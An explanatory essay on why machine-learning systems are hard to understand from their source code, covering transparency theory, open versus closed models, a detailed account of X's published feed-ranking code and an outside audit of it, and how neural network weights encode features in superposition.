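# Why machine-learning systems that interact with people are hard to understand from their source code

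## What is there to understand besides the source code?

A machine-learning system, such as a spam filter, credit score, social media feed or chat assistant, is software whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples. In conventional software, programmers write the rules, and another programmer with enough patience can read them. Machine learning replaces many of these handwritten rules with a long list of numbers, produced by running the training procedure on data. Someone who reads the source code can therefore learn how the system trains and runs but still be unable to say what it will do.

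### The parts of a system

The source code is the set of human-written instructions that train a model and later run it. The training data are the examples the model learns from, and the weights are the numbers inside it that training sets. People choose much of this by hand. In a system that sorts loan applicants into "safe" and "risky", for instance, the designers choose which facts about an applicant go in and which labels can come out. But a learning algorithm uses labelled cases to generate the function that connects the two, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) point out in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) make a similar distinction for language models in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, separating the architecture's rules for passing information between layers from the weights, which training produces.

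Configuration is whatever people supply when the system runs, such as switches, thresholds and prompts. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. With the same code and the same weights, an applicant with a safety score of 0.62 gets the loan if the bank sets the cut-off at 0.6, but not if it sets it at 0.7. A social media feed typically has more such settings. It predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or share a post, multiplies each prediction by a fixed number and adds up the results to rank the post. These multipliers are called ranking weights, but they are configuration, distinct from the weights inside the model.

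Around all this stand the users, whose clicks and messages are the system's inputs, and outside services such as search engines.

### The same code with different numbers

One line of code is enough to show how much the weights can settle. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and let the program output 1 when

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. This is a perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks. With w1 = 1, w2 = 1 and b = −1.5 it computes AND: the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With b = −0.5 it computes OR, and one input is enough.

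| x1 | x2 | Sum with b = −1.5 | Output (AND) | Sum with b = −0.5 | Output (OR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Someone who has the line of code but not the three numbers cannot tell which of these programs it is. The code does rule some programs out. For example, no choice of numbers makes this line compute "exactly one of the two". That would require w1 + b and w2 + b to be above 0 and b to be 0 or below, but then w1 + w2 + b is also above 0, so the program outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A large model's source code also limits what the model can do, but those limits are very wide.

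A short training program can find suitable numbers. It starts with all three at 0 and goes through the four input pairs in the order of the table, repeatedly. When the output is right, it changes nothing. When the output is 0 and should have been 1, it adds x1 to w1, x2 to w2 and 1 to b. When the output is 1 and should have been 0, it subtracts the same amounts. Given the four correct answers for OR, it settles at (1, 1, 0). Given the four for AND, it settles at (2, 1, −2). The training code is identical in both cases, and only two of the four answers in the data differ.

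The weights (2, 1, −2) and (1, 1, −1.5) compute the same function, so we can't easily tell from the weights what the program does either. Here we can find out by working out four sums, one for each possible input, but a program that takes a photograph or a paragraph of text has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all.

### One request to a chat assistant

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. Before the question reaches the model, the provider's software usually puts a system prompt in front of it, a text of instructions that most providers keep hidden, and it may add notes from the user's earlier conversations. These additions matter, because language models are very sensitive to small differences in their prompts, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*

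A tokenizer then cuts the whole text into short pieces called tokens and turns them into numbers. The source code specifies the arithmetic done on these numbers, and the weights determine the result, a probability for every token that could come next.

Another setting controls how the system picks one token from that list. Suppose the reply so far is "Rain is", and the model gives "likely" a probability of 0.6, "possible" 0.3 and "unlikely" 0.1. A system that always takes the most probable token will write "likely", while one that draws at random according to the probabilities will write "unlikely" one time in ten. A common setting, the temperature (T), makes the probabilities more or less even. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so "unlikely" appears about one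 time in fifty. Changing the temperature can therefore change the forecast a user reads without changing the weights.

Most assistants would look the forecast up. The model outputs a request for a web search, and a program around the model, called the harness, carries it out. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam et al., 2026) describes the harness as the program that calls the model, executes the tools the model's output requests, returns the results as new input, keeps the accumulated text and helps decide when to stop. The forecast then comes from a weather site whose contents neither the programmers nor the training data determine. A filter may still block or alter the reply before it appears.

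An observer who sees only the reply cannot tell which of these parts produced it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. They cite a system whose arithmetic improved once its builders connected it to a calculator, which is not evidence about the language model's own ability. The reply also depends on how much computation the system uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), recent gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it generates an answer.

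### Two meanings of "interactive"

In research on human–computer interaction, "interactive" refers to a way of teaching a system. *Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) proposed that users should train a classifier, view its output and correct it in a quick cycle. The paper's tool, Crayons, let designers with no knowledge of image processing build camera-based interfaces by painting on pictures. Knox's course slides, also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce one of the paper's examples. The user dabs a little paint on a hand and on the background. The first classifier roughly identifies the skin but labels too much of it as background. The user paints over the skin it missed, and the second classifier labels most of the hand as skin, along with some of the background. One more round of painting gives a usable result.

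The training data in this example depend on the classifier's mistakes, because designers painted only where something had gone wrong. Twenty images of about 77,000 pixels each could yield more than a million labelled examples, but designers usually labelled closer to 100,000. Crayons also computed more than 150 properties for each pixel, and the algorithm selected between three and fifteen of them for a given classifier. The designers' strokes and the algorithm's selection are not in the Crayons source code.

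*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the updates in interactive machine-learning systems as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect and by a small amount. The system also influences its users. In one case, music students trained a neural network to turn gestures into sounds, and some of them changed their goals to suit what the network could learn. A professional cellist who trained a gesture recogniser with the same software discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Amershi and colleagues conclude that nobody can study such a system in isolation from its user.

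Knox's definition adds that the person gives input intentionally, in the role of a teacher. Most people who use a feed or a recommender don't intend to teach it, so the word "interactive" also has a broader meaning. In this sense, a deployed system is interactive whenever its inputs depend on its own earlier outputs. For example, users can only like a film that the recommender has shown them, and that like then shapes the next recommendations. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives or learns from. A chat assistant can have one even while its weights stay fixed, because its earlier replies and search results become part of its input. "Interactive machine-learning system" covers both systems that people teach intentionally and deployed systems whose outputs affect their later inputs.

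### What "understanding" can mean

People who say they understand a system, or that nobody does, may mean different things by "understand". The least demanding kind of understanding is being able to describe what the system does. For a spam filter, this means counting how much spam it catches and lets through, and how many good messages it deletes and delivers.

Predicting new cases is harder. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the usual guarantee of statistical learning, which is that if future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, the error rates will with high probability stay close to those in the test. In their example, a home pregnancy test tried out on teenagers might not work as well for middle-aged users. The guarantee also covers only error rates, so it can't be used to predict which messages the filter will get wrong. For systems in a feedback loop, the assumption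 that the distribution stays the same is doubtful from the start.

Explaining a system's mechanism means identifying its parts and the causal relations among them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, inputs and outputs alone are not enough to do this, no matter how many we collect.

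A full account of how a system works can still leave open whether its decisions are justified. When a court or a bank relies on a score, Scantamburlo and colleagues would ask, among other things, whether the system left out information that ought not to count and whether it ran under the conditions it was designed and authorised for. A formula that adds points for each prior arrest, for example, may be easy to read. But if the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same offences, the formula carries that skew into sentencing, and a reader cannot detect it from the formula alone.

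Finally, someone may want to change a system's behaviour and be sure of the effect. Sometimes this takes very little insight. Anyone can raise a spam filter's threshold so that it deletes fewer good messages and lets more spam through, without knowing how it computes its scores. But other attempts go wrong. Amershi and colleagues recount experiments in which people taught a simulated frog to reach water by giving it rewards. People reward more readily than they punish, and with a common class of learning algorithms this bias led the frog to avoid the water, presumably because reaching it ended the exercise and stopped the rewards. The problem came from combining the algorithm with the way people gave rewards, even though the algorithm and the teachers' wishes were both clear enough.

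### Sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow its workings. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons for this. Companies and states keep systems secret, most people lack the technical training to read code, and learned models are opaque in themselves because of how their algorithms work and the scale at which they run. Burrell traces the third to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and the way people reason and attach meaning to things.

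These kinds of opacity need different remedies. Publication ends secrecy, and several companies have tried it, including X, which released code for its feed. Education or hiring an expert addresses illiteracy. Neither remedy makes the model itself easier to understand, which is why disputes about "opening the black box" so often go unresolved. One side asks for disclosure, and the other points out that engineers who already have full access are puzzled too.

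Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and asks what skilled people with full access may still fail to know. She divides transparency into three kinds:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the whole turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

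For the perceptron above, knowing that the program computes AND is functional knowledge. Knowing that it does this with a weighted sum and a threshold is structural knowledge. Knowing that somebody loaded −0.5 by mistake on Tuesday is run knowledge.

Creel's examples show that a person can have one kind without the others. Climate modellers patch their programs with local fixes that have no basis in theory. The fixes work, but they can change the overall algorithm so much that nobody can state it. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were meant to calculate, but they found coding errors in them only by running the same model on both and comparing the results. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in memory and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by studying the source code.

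Neural networks fit the scheme a little awkwardly because they involve at least two algorithms, one that learns and one that results from learning. Specialists understand the learning algorithm quite well. Given the weights, they can even trace an input through a small network, neuron by neuron. In Creel's view they still lack functional transparency, because they cannot learn from the trace how the learned algorithm arrives at a classification or how much each neuron contributed. She also disputes the suggestion that a process becomes transparent once somebody could in principle check each step. Checking a long enough program would take more than a human lifetime, and even a checker who finished might not see how the steps work together.

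Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the ideal of transparency itself. This ideal rests on the assumption that observing a system lets people understand it, and that understanding it lets them control it. They list ten limitations of the ideal. For example, disclosure achieves little when those exposed are powerful enough to ignore it. It can also bury an important document under thousands of trivial ones, deliberately or not. And it leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on information that may mean nothing to them. Ananny and Crawford prefer to look across a system, at the people, institutions and machines it connects, rather than only inside it.

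Their case rests on history and social theory, and they grant that looking inside a system can bring real insight. The chat assistant still supports their main point, because inspecting the model would not have revealed tomorrow's weather in Leeds. The forecast came from somewhere else. Joshua Kroll takes a different approach. He objects to calling systems inscrutable, arguing that people can always study a technology's design goals and its measured results.

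### Degrees of openness

What researchers can learn also depends on what the developer releases. Closed models give the least access. People use them through a web page or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the provider's computers. This is called black-box access because researchers can see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. An open-weight release includes the weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. This gives researchers white-box access, which means they can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. Michaelov and colleagues have worked out which research aims each kind of access supports.

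| Aim | Closed model | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that a system can do something at all | Yes | Yes |
| Generate candidate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Establish how a model behaves on given inputs | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the model from the product | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, and with information that providers withhold | Yes |
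| Explain behaviour from internal activity | No | Sometimes; may need training data or training code |

The condition about versions is serious. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

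Understanding a model's output can also require information that the developer withholds. A doctor who consults a model about a diagnosis would want to know how confident the model is. Most methods of estimating confidence use the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, but a fully closed product does not provide them. Asking the model to state a percentage is a poor substitute, because the stated number may not match the computed probability.

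Open weights remove most of these obstacles, though hardware and software versions can still change the results. They are also widely available, as 21 of the 23 model families that Stoltz and colleagues list include at least one open-weight model. This count somewhat overstates their availability, because a family can also include closed models. Google's entry, for example, combines the downloadable Gemma with the commercial Gemini.

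Open weights leave out the model's history. A researcher who suspects that a behaviour comes from the training data cannot settle the question from the weights alone. Lin and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard for a fully open model. They represent training as a graph whose points are artifacts, such as a body of text or a set of weights, and whose links are the computations that turn some artifacts into others. A model qualifies only if everything upstream of its weights is public, including the data, the code and the configuration of each computation. A model adapted from open weights fails the test if the original developer kept the training corpus private.

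Tracing a model's data has to stop at some point, and Lin and colleagues admit that they choose that point by judgement. They accept widely used public datasets as starting points and do not trace each text back to its author. For their demonstration, they used only a handful of processors to train a model that reorders search results. Within these limits, full openness lets a researcher remove one dataset, train the model again and see what changes, which the weights alone do not allow.

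## What did X's published code reveal about its feed?

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its feed's code in detail, and it has done so repeatedly since 2023. The code shows the steps that produce the default "For You" timeline and the reactions the system predicts for each post. It shows much less about which posts rank highest, because that depends on configuration and trained models that X published late, in part or not at all.

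### The releases

Twitter put the first code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer's 2026 audit of the code). In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, Sol Messing saw no sign that the code was fake but called it highly redacted and incomplete.

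X has made only two substantial updates to this first repository, in July 2023 and September 2025. The second added 65,319 lines and connected the feed to Grok, the company's large language model.

On 20 January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). An update on 15 May added a small ranking model that people could run themselves. An anonymous analysis, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), calls this model a two-layer toy and notes that X withheld the weights of the model it actually uses.

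X's fullest release came on 13 August 2026. It added the ranking weights in use, the code that filters posts and scores spam, and the code X uses to train and run its ranking model, Phoenix, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report whose title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like". The new codebase is 10 to 15 times its previous size, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

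### From candidates to a timeline

The order of the steps has stayed much the same across the releases. In the 2025 version, when a user opens the For You timeline, the software first gathers about 1,700 posts that the feed might show. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the software finds the others with models of people's interests and past interactions. Filters then discard duplicates, posts that are too old and posts the user has already seen.

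For each remaining post, the software fetches further information, such as whether the author has a verified account, and passes it to a ranking model. The model outputs a probability for each reaction the user might have, and the software combines these into one score with the ranking weights:

score = (like weight × probability of a like) + (reply weight × probability of a reply) + …

The software then multiplies the score by further factors, for example to push down posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A second set of filters can remove unsafe posts, and a final step mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

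The system of August 2026 follows the same plan with different components. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, while Phoenix and an older tool search posts from everyone else. Phoenix then predicts the reactions. Rescoring cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter, and reduces the weight of each further post by the same author, down to a minimum multiplier of 0.25. Another component reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Antipov also describes a boost for little-known authors, which moves their posts towards roughly 15th or 16th place if the posts are less than a day old and have few views.

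Anyone who can read code can follow rules like these and use them to fully answer some common questions, such as why a post disappears from the feed after 48 hours.

### An audit of the 2025 code

Outsiders rarely audit a platform by reading its code. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code directly, and that one dealt with news apps. Their audit covers the first repository as it stood after the 2025 update, but not the one from January 2026, which appeared after they had begun.

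The 2025 code has about 615,000 lines. Someone who read all of them would still miss most of what drives the feed, because X left out the models' weights, the thresholds, the settings of its experiments and the prompts for Grok. Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished timeline. They used X's public statements to choose which components to inspect, then traced each one back to whatever produces it. At each step they checked that the pipeline X serves to users could reach the component. When a trace led outside the repository, they recorded a dead end. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references and verified every claim about the code themselves.

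They sorted the components into four classes:

- Class I is fully inspectable. The repository contains both the logic and the values it uses.
- Class II depends on configuration. The logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- Class III shows only an interface. The code calls an outside service or a proprietary model, and a reader can see what comes back but not how.
- Class IV is opaque. The code mentions the component by name and nothing more.

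Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by following one reply through the system. The reply's author has a paid "Blue" checkmark, and the person who may see the reply does not follow the author.

| Step | What happens to the reply | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sourcing | A service merges about 35 sources of posts from outside the viewer's network | II, with some sources in III |
| First filters | The reply stays if it is under 48 hours old, no duplicate and new to the viewer | I |
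| Added information | Outside services supply the author's Blue status, a similarity score and, if switched on, Grok's labels | III |
| Ranking | A model called Navi predicts 15 reactions, and the code adds them up and rescores the total | III for the model, II for the ranking weights and factors |
| Later filters | If switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent | II, using labels from III |
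| Mixing | The timeline combines the ranked posts with about twenty other modules | I, except a video carousel in IV |

The rescoring step multiplies the post's score by two factors, one because the viewer doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Both factors are 0.75 in the published code, so the reply keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its score. But 0.75 is only the default, which the software uses if no other value is supplied, and X may well supply one.

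The 2025 code contains 30 ranking weights, all of which default to 0.0. With those values every post would score zero, so X must set at least some of them elsewhere. The code does give the permitted ranges. The weight for a predicted report can be anywhere from −20,000 to 0, so an expected report never helps a post. For 22 of the other weights the range is −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader can't tell whether the predicted reaction counts for or against a post.

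Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the code that serves the timeline, where understanding it requires something missing from the release. One is the values of the ranking weights, and two more are the ranking models. Several others involve Grok. When Grok is switched on, it attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including labels such as "spam" and "low quality", but the release does not define these labels or include the prompts that produce them. Others are lists that X keeps elsewhere. One table marks certain posts as "evergreen", which gives them extra routes into the pool of candidates, but the release does not include the criteria for choosing them.

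One of Grok's labels records a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and the audit found no filter, model input or rescoring factor in the released code that uses it. But the software can log how many posts of each leaning it served to a given user, although this logging is off by default. The repository doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what other services do with the counts.

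The audit also found old code that could mislead even a careful reader. The 2025 update rebuilt the For You timeline around a single pipeline but left in place three pipelines from 2023 that the new product never runs. These old files refer to 36 settings that no longer exist in the code. One let verified authors' posts reach strangers without the usual sign of interest from the viewer's network, and others filtered posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who assumed the files were still in use would report secret settings behind rules that the released feed no longer applies. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made this mistake themselves if they had not checked which code the pipeline can reach.

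Their check traces only how components connect in the released code, and X may deploy something different. Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had two substantial updates in three years, so it is at best an old version of what X runs.

### What would close the gaps

Bekavac and Mayer ask X to document the language model, including its prompts, its training objectives and how well it performs on each label. They also ask X to release the configuration in use, including the ranking weights and the switches for Grok, so that Class II components can be fully inspected. Finally, they want X to mark which pipelines actually run, and to number its releases to match the live system so that auditors can date their findings.

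Grok, a language model, may label the same post differently on a second run. X's software stores each label and reuses it, so to explain a past decision, an auditor would need the stored label as well as the prompt and the model.

European law offers a way to request such material. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, such as those to elections or public health, and the act lists recommender design as a factor in those risks. They must also explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic, and approved researchers can request non-public data.

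The act does not mention source code, but its article on researchers' access does not exclude it. X published its code voluntarily. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company 120 million euros for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. None concerned the ranking of posts. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their dead ends as a list of precise requests to make under the act. That seems the best use of a partial release, since a researcher who knows that a table of evergreen posts exists can ask for it by name.

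### What the ranking weights decide

Twitter's ranking weights were public for a while in 2023. The documentation of a companion repository gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, equal to 150 likes. Press accounts from that spring give different figures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points out that Twitter changed the file soon after the release, which may be why the figures differ.

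The release of August 2026 filled this gap for the new system. Antipov lists the main values:

| Predicted reaction | Ranking weight, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
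| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The ranking weights apply to the viewer's predicted reactions, not to the number of likes or reports a post has received. Some readers concluded from the table that a single report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. If a report were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term in the sum would be a little under half the size of the like term.

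The reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5 between 2023 and 2026. To see what such a change can do, suppose a user is fairly likely to like post A and slightly more likely to reply to post B than to A. The like weight in this example is fixed at 0.5, the value X published in both years.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
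| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.185 | 0.100 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.2125 | 0.085 |

Changing the reply weight from its 2023 value to its August 2026 value moves post A ahead of post B, even if the source code and the model stay the same. The order flips at a reply weight of exactly 8. The ranking weights alone don't determine the order, however. If post A came from an account the user doesn't follow, the factor of 0.75 would reduce its score from 0.100 to 0.075, and post B would rank first again.

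*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) rebuilds the 2023 ranking from the published code and focuses on the score being a sum rather than on its weights. Because the score is a sum, a post with few expected replies can make up for them with enough expected likes. Li and Gao ran variants of the system in a simulation calibrated on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts that linked to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce the advantage.

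The result comes from a simulation and depends on counting replies as thoughtful reactions, but many replies are angry. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been making people see more of the posts that provoked them. In the same post, which Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces, he said X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends. A single reply weight therefore no longer describes how the feed treats replies. Even so, nobody outside the company could have tested the effect of the sum on its own without the published code.

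By early December 2026, the like weight had changed to 0.708 and the "not interested" weight to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of Claude. The "not interested" penalty has become milder relative to likes, although Mick presents it as harsher. In August, one "not interested" weighed as much as 86.4 likes with the same probability, and on Mick's figures it now weighs as much as 78.7. Only the ratios matter, because multiplying every ranking weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged.

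### The case for publishing, and the criticism

According to *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*, Musk argued in 2023 that publishing the code would be "incredibly embarrassing at first" but would lead to rapid improvement and earn users' trust. In August 2026, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could now see the systems that filter out problematic posts, run some components themselves and propose changes to the code. X also let outside specialists review the release in advance. It began testing a page called Under the Hood, where selected users can see whether X has given their account or posts labels that limit their reach. The page is probably more useful than the code to someone who wants to know why their posts reach few people.

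X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company says that publishing them would help spammers and others evade the rules. The worry is reasonable, since Mick's thread ends with a long list of tips for writing posts that the feed will favour. Bekavac and Mayer accept that security and trade secrets justify some omissions, but they point out that outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission is justified on those grounds.

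Within days of the first release, critics complained that code without data explains little, and some called the publication "completely dishonest" for this reason, as Robison (2023) reported in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*. The August 2026 release only partly addresses this complaint. X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations so that people could run the code without X's internal systems. A model trained on invented users will learn different weights from one trained on real users, so it can show how the software works but can't be relied on to predict what a real person will see.

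Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Joshua Kroll and colleagues raised this problem for disclosed software in general in 2017, and publishing more code does not solve it. In the autumn of 2026 X began labelling posts that fish for replies, and the published description says that predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of such posts. Mick found that the last switch controlling this was missing from the public code, so readers have to guess whether it is on, though he thinks it probably is.

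### From written rules to a transformer

The first repository grew over many years, as different teams added services and hand-designed measurements. One of these measurements, a reputation score, starts with a raw value based on an account's position in the network of who follows whom. The code converts this value with the formula 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw value), then rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. Anyone can use the formula to calculate that a raw value of one ten-millionth gives a score of 46, before a further adjustment that penalises accounts following many more people than follow them.

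The code X published in January 2026 replaced much of this machinery with a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chat assistants. It takes a record of the user's past actions and predicts what the user will do with each new post. X said that people no longer design measurements of relevance by hand, and that this "significantly reduces the complexity in our data pipelines and serving infrastructure". helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, compares the old system to a city built in layers and describes the new one as a single model with some plumbing around it.

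The code became more compact because a learned model does not need separate code for each factor it takes into account. If users tend to ignore posts from a certain kind of account, training adjusts the weights, and nobody has to write a rule. The new code therefore contains fewer rules, although the feed may treat posts in as many different ways as before. As with the perceptron, X could use the same code to train a model on different data and get a feed that favors different posts. The ranking weights, filters and training code added in August reveal much about how X produces the model and what happens before and after the prediction, but little about what the model has learned.

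*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues as its main criticism that preferences once visible in the source code are now inside the trained model. It also claims that the model favours right-wing populists because their posts provoke more reactions. The first claim follows from the design, but only measurements of the feed's behaviour could settle the second.

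The paid checkmark is a clearer example because the audit traced it through successive versions of the code. In March 2023 the code multiplied a Blue-verified author's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for viewers who didn't. Twitter could override these defaults, but anyone reading the code could see that paying for the badge was meant to buy reach, and roughly how much. By 2025 the multipliers were gone, and the author's verification status was one of the inputs to the ranking model. It may now raise a post's score, lower it or barely change it. To find out, Bekavac and Mayer would need the model so they could score matched posts with and without the badge.

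## Why can specialists not read a network's behaviour off its weights?

If X published everything, including the trained weights of Phoenix and every setting in use, an auditor could find the weights that multiply the paid-checkmark input, since the code shows where they are. But their effect on the final score depends on every later step in calculating it, and so on the other weights and the rest of the post. She could test the checkmark's effect by running the model on as many posts as she liked, but she would learn only about those posts.

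Researchers with white-box access cannot read a network's behaviour off its weights either. They have all the information, because the code, the weights and the input together determine every number the network computes, but it is in a form that is hard to interpret.

### Weights without names

No choice of weights lets the perceptron described earlier compute "exactly one of the two". Two intermediate units, called hidden units or neurons, are enough to fix this. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU:

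A = max(0, x1 + x2)

B = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = A − 2B

If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. If only one is 1, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. If both are 1, A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 0.

The file that stores this network contains only numbers in a fixed order. Nothing in it corresponds to the names A and B, and either unit can come first.

| Position in the file | Original | Units swapped |
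| --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden unit (two weights and a constant) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Second hidden unit | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Output weights | 1, −2 | −2, 1 |

The two columns differ in four of their eight numbers but compute the same function. The hidden units in a layer of 512 can be arranged in more than 10^1166 orders without changing the function. We can also multiply the three numbers of unit A by any positive number, such as 10, and divide its output weight by the same number without changing the output for any input.

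In some parts of a network, the weights can be changed even more freely without affecting behaviour. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the lists of numbers with which a language model represents words. Someone could apply a random invertible linear transformation to all these lists and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, although every number in every list might have changed. The individual positions in such a list therefore have no meaning of their own. It does make sense to ask what a single hidden unit responds to, because ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, individual positions also have no meaning of their own in the channel through which a transformer's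 layers pass information to each other.

Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same code on the same data produce different weights, even if the models behave alike. A researcher who has worked out what unit 37 does in one model can't assume that unit 37 does the same thing in the other.

These symmetries alone would make a network only a little harder to understand. A programmer can work out what a program's renamed variables mean by looking at how the program uses each one. The same method works for the small network above, where A counts the inputs that are 1 and B is positive only if both are. But in a large network, single units rarely have such a simple role.

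### Several features in one unit

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Elhage and colleagues explain this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the network's activity instead of its own neuron.

Two numbers can hold two features easily, one in each. They can also hold three, if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

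feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features that are present by adding up their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's direction, multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −1/2. Every feature that is present therefore disturbs the readings of the other two. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and a ReLU can remove some of it.

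| Features present | Stored point | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network reads it perfectly. When two are present, it identifies the right two but reads each at half its strength. When all three are present, the stored point is the same as when none are.

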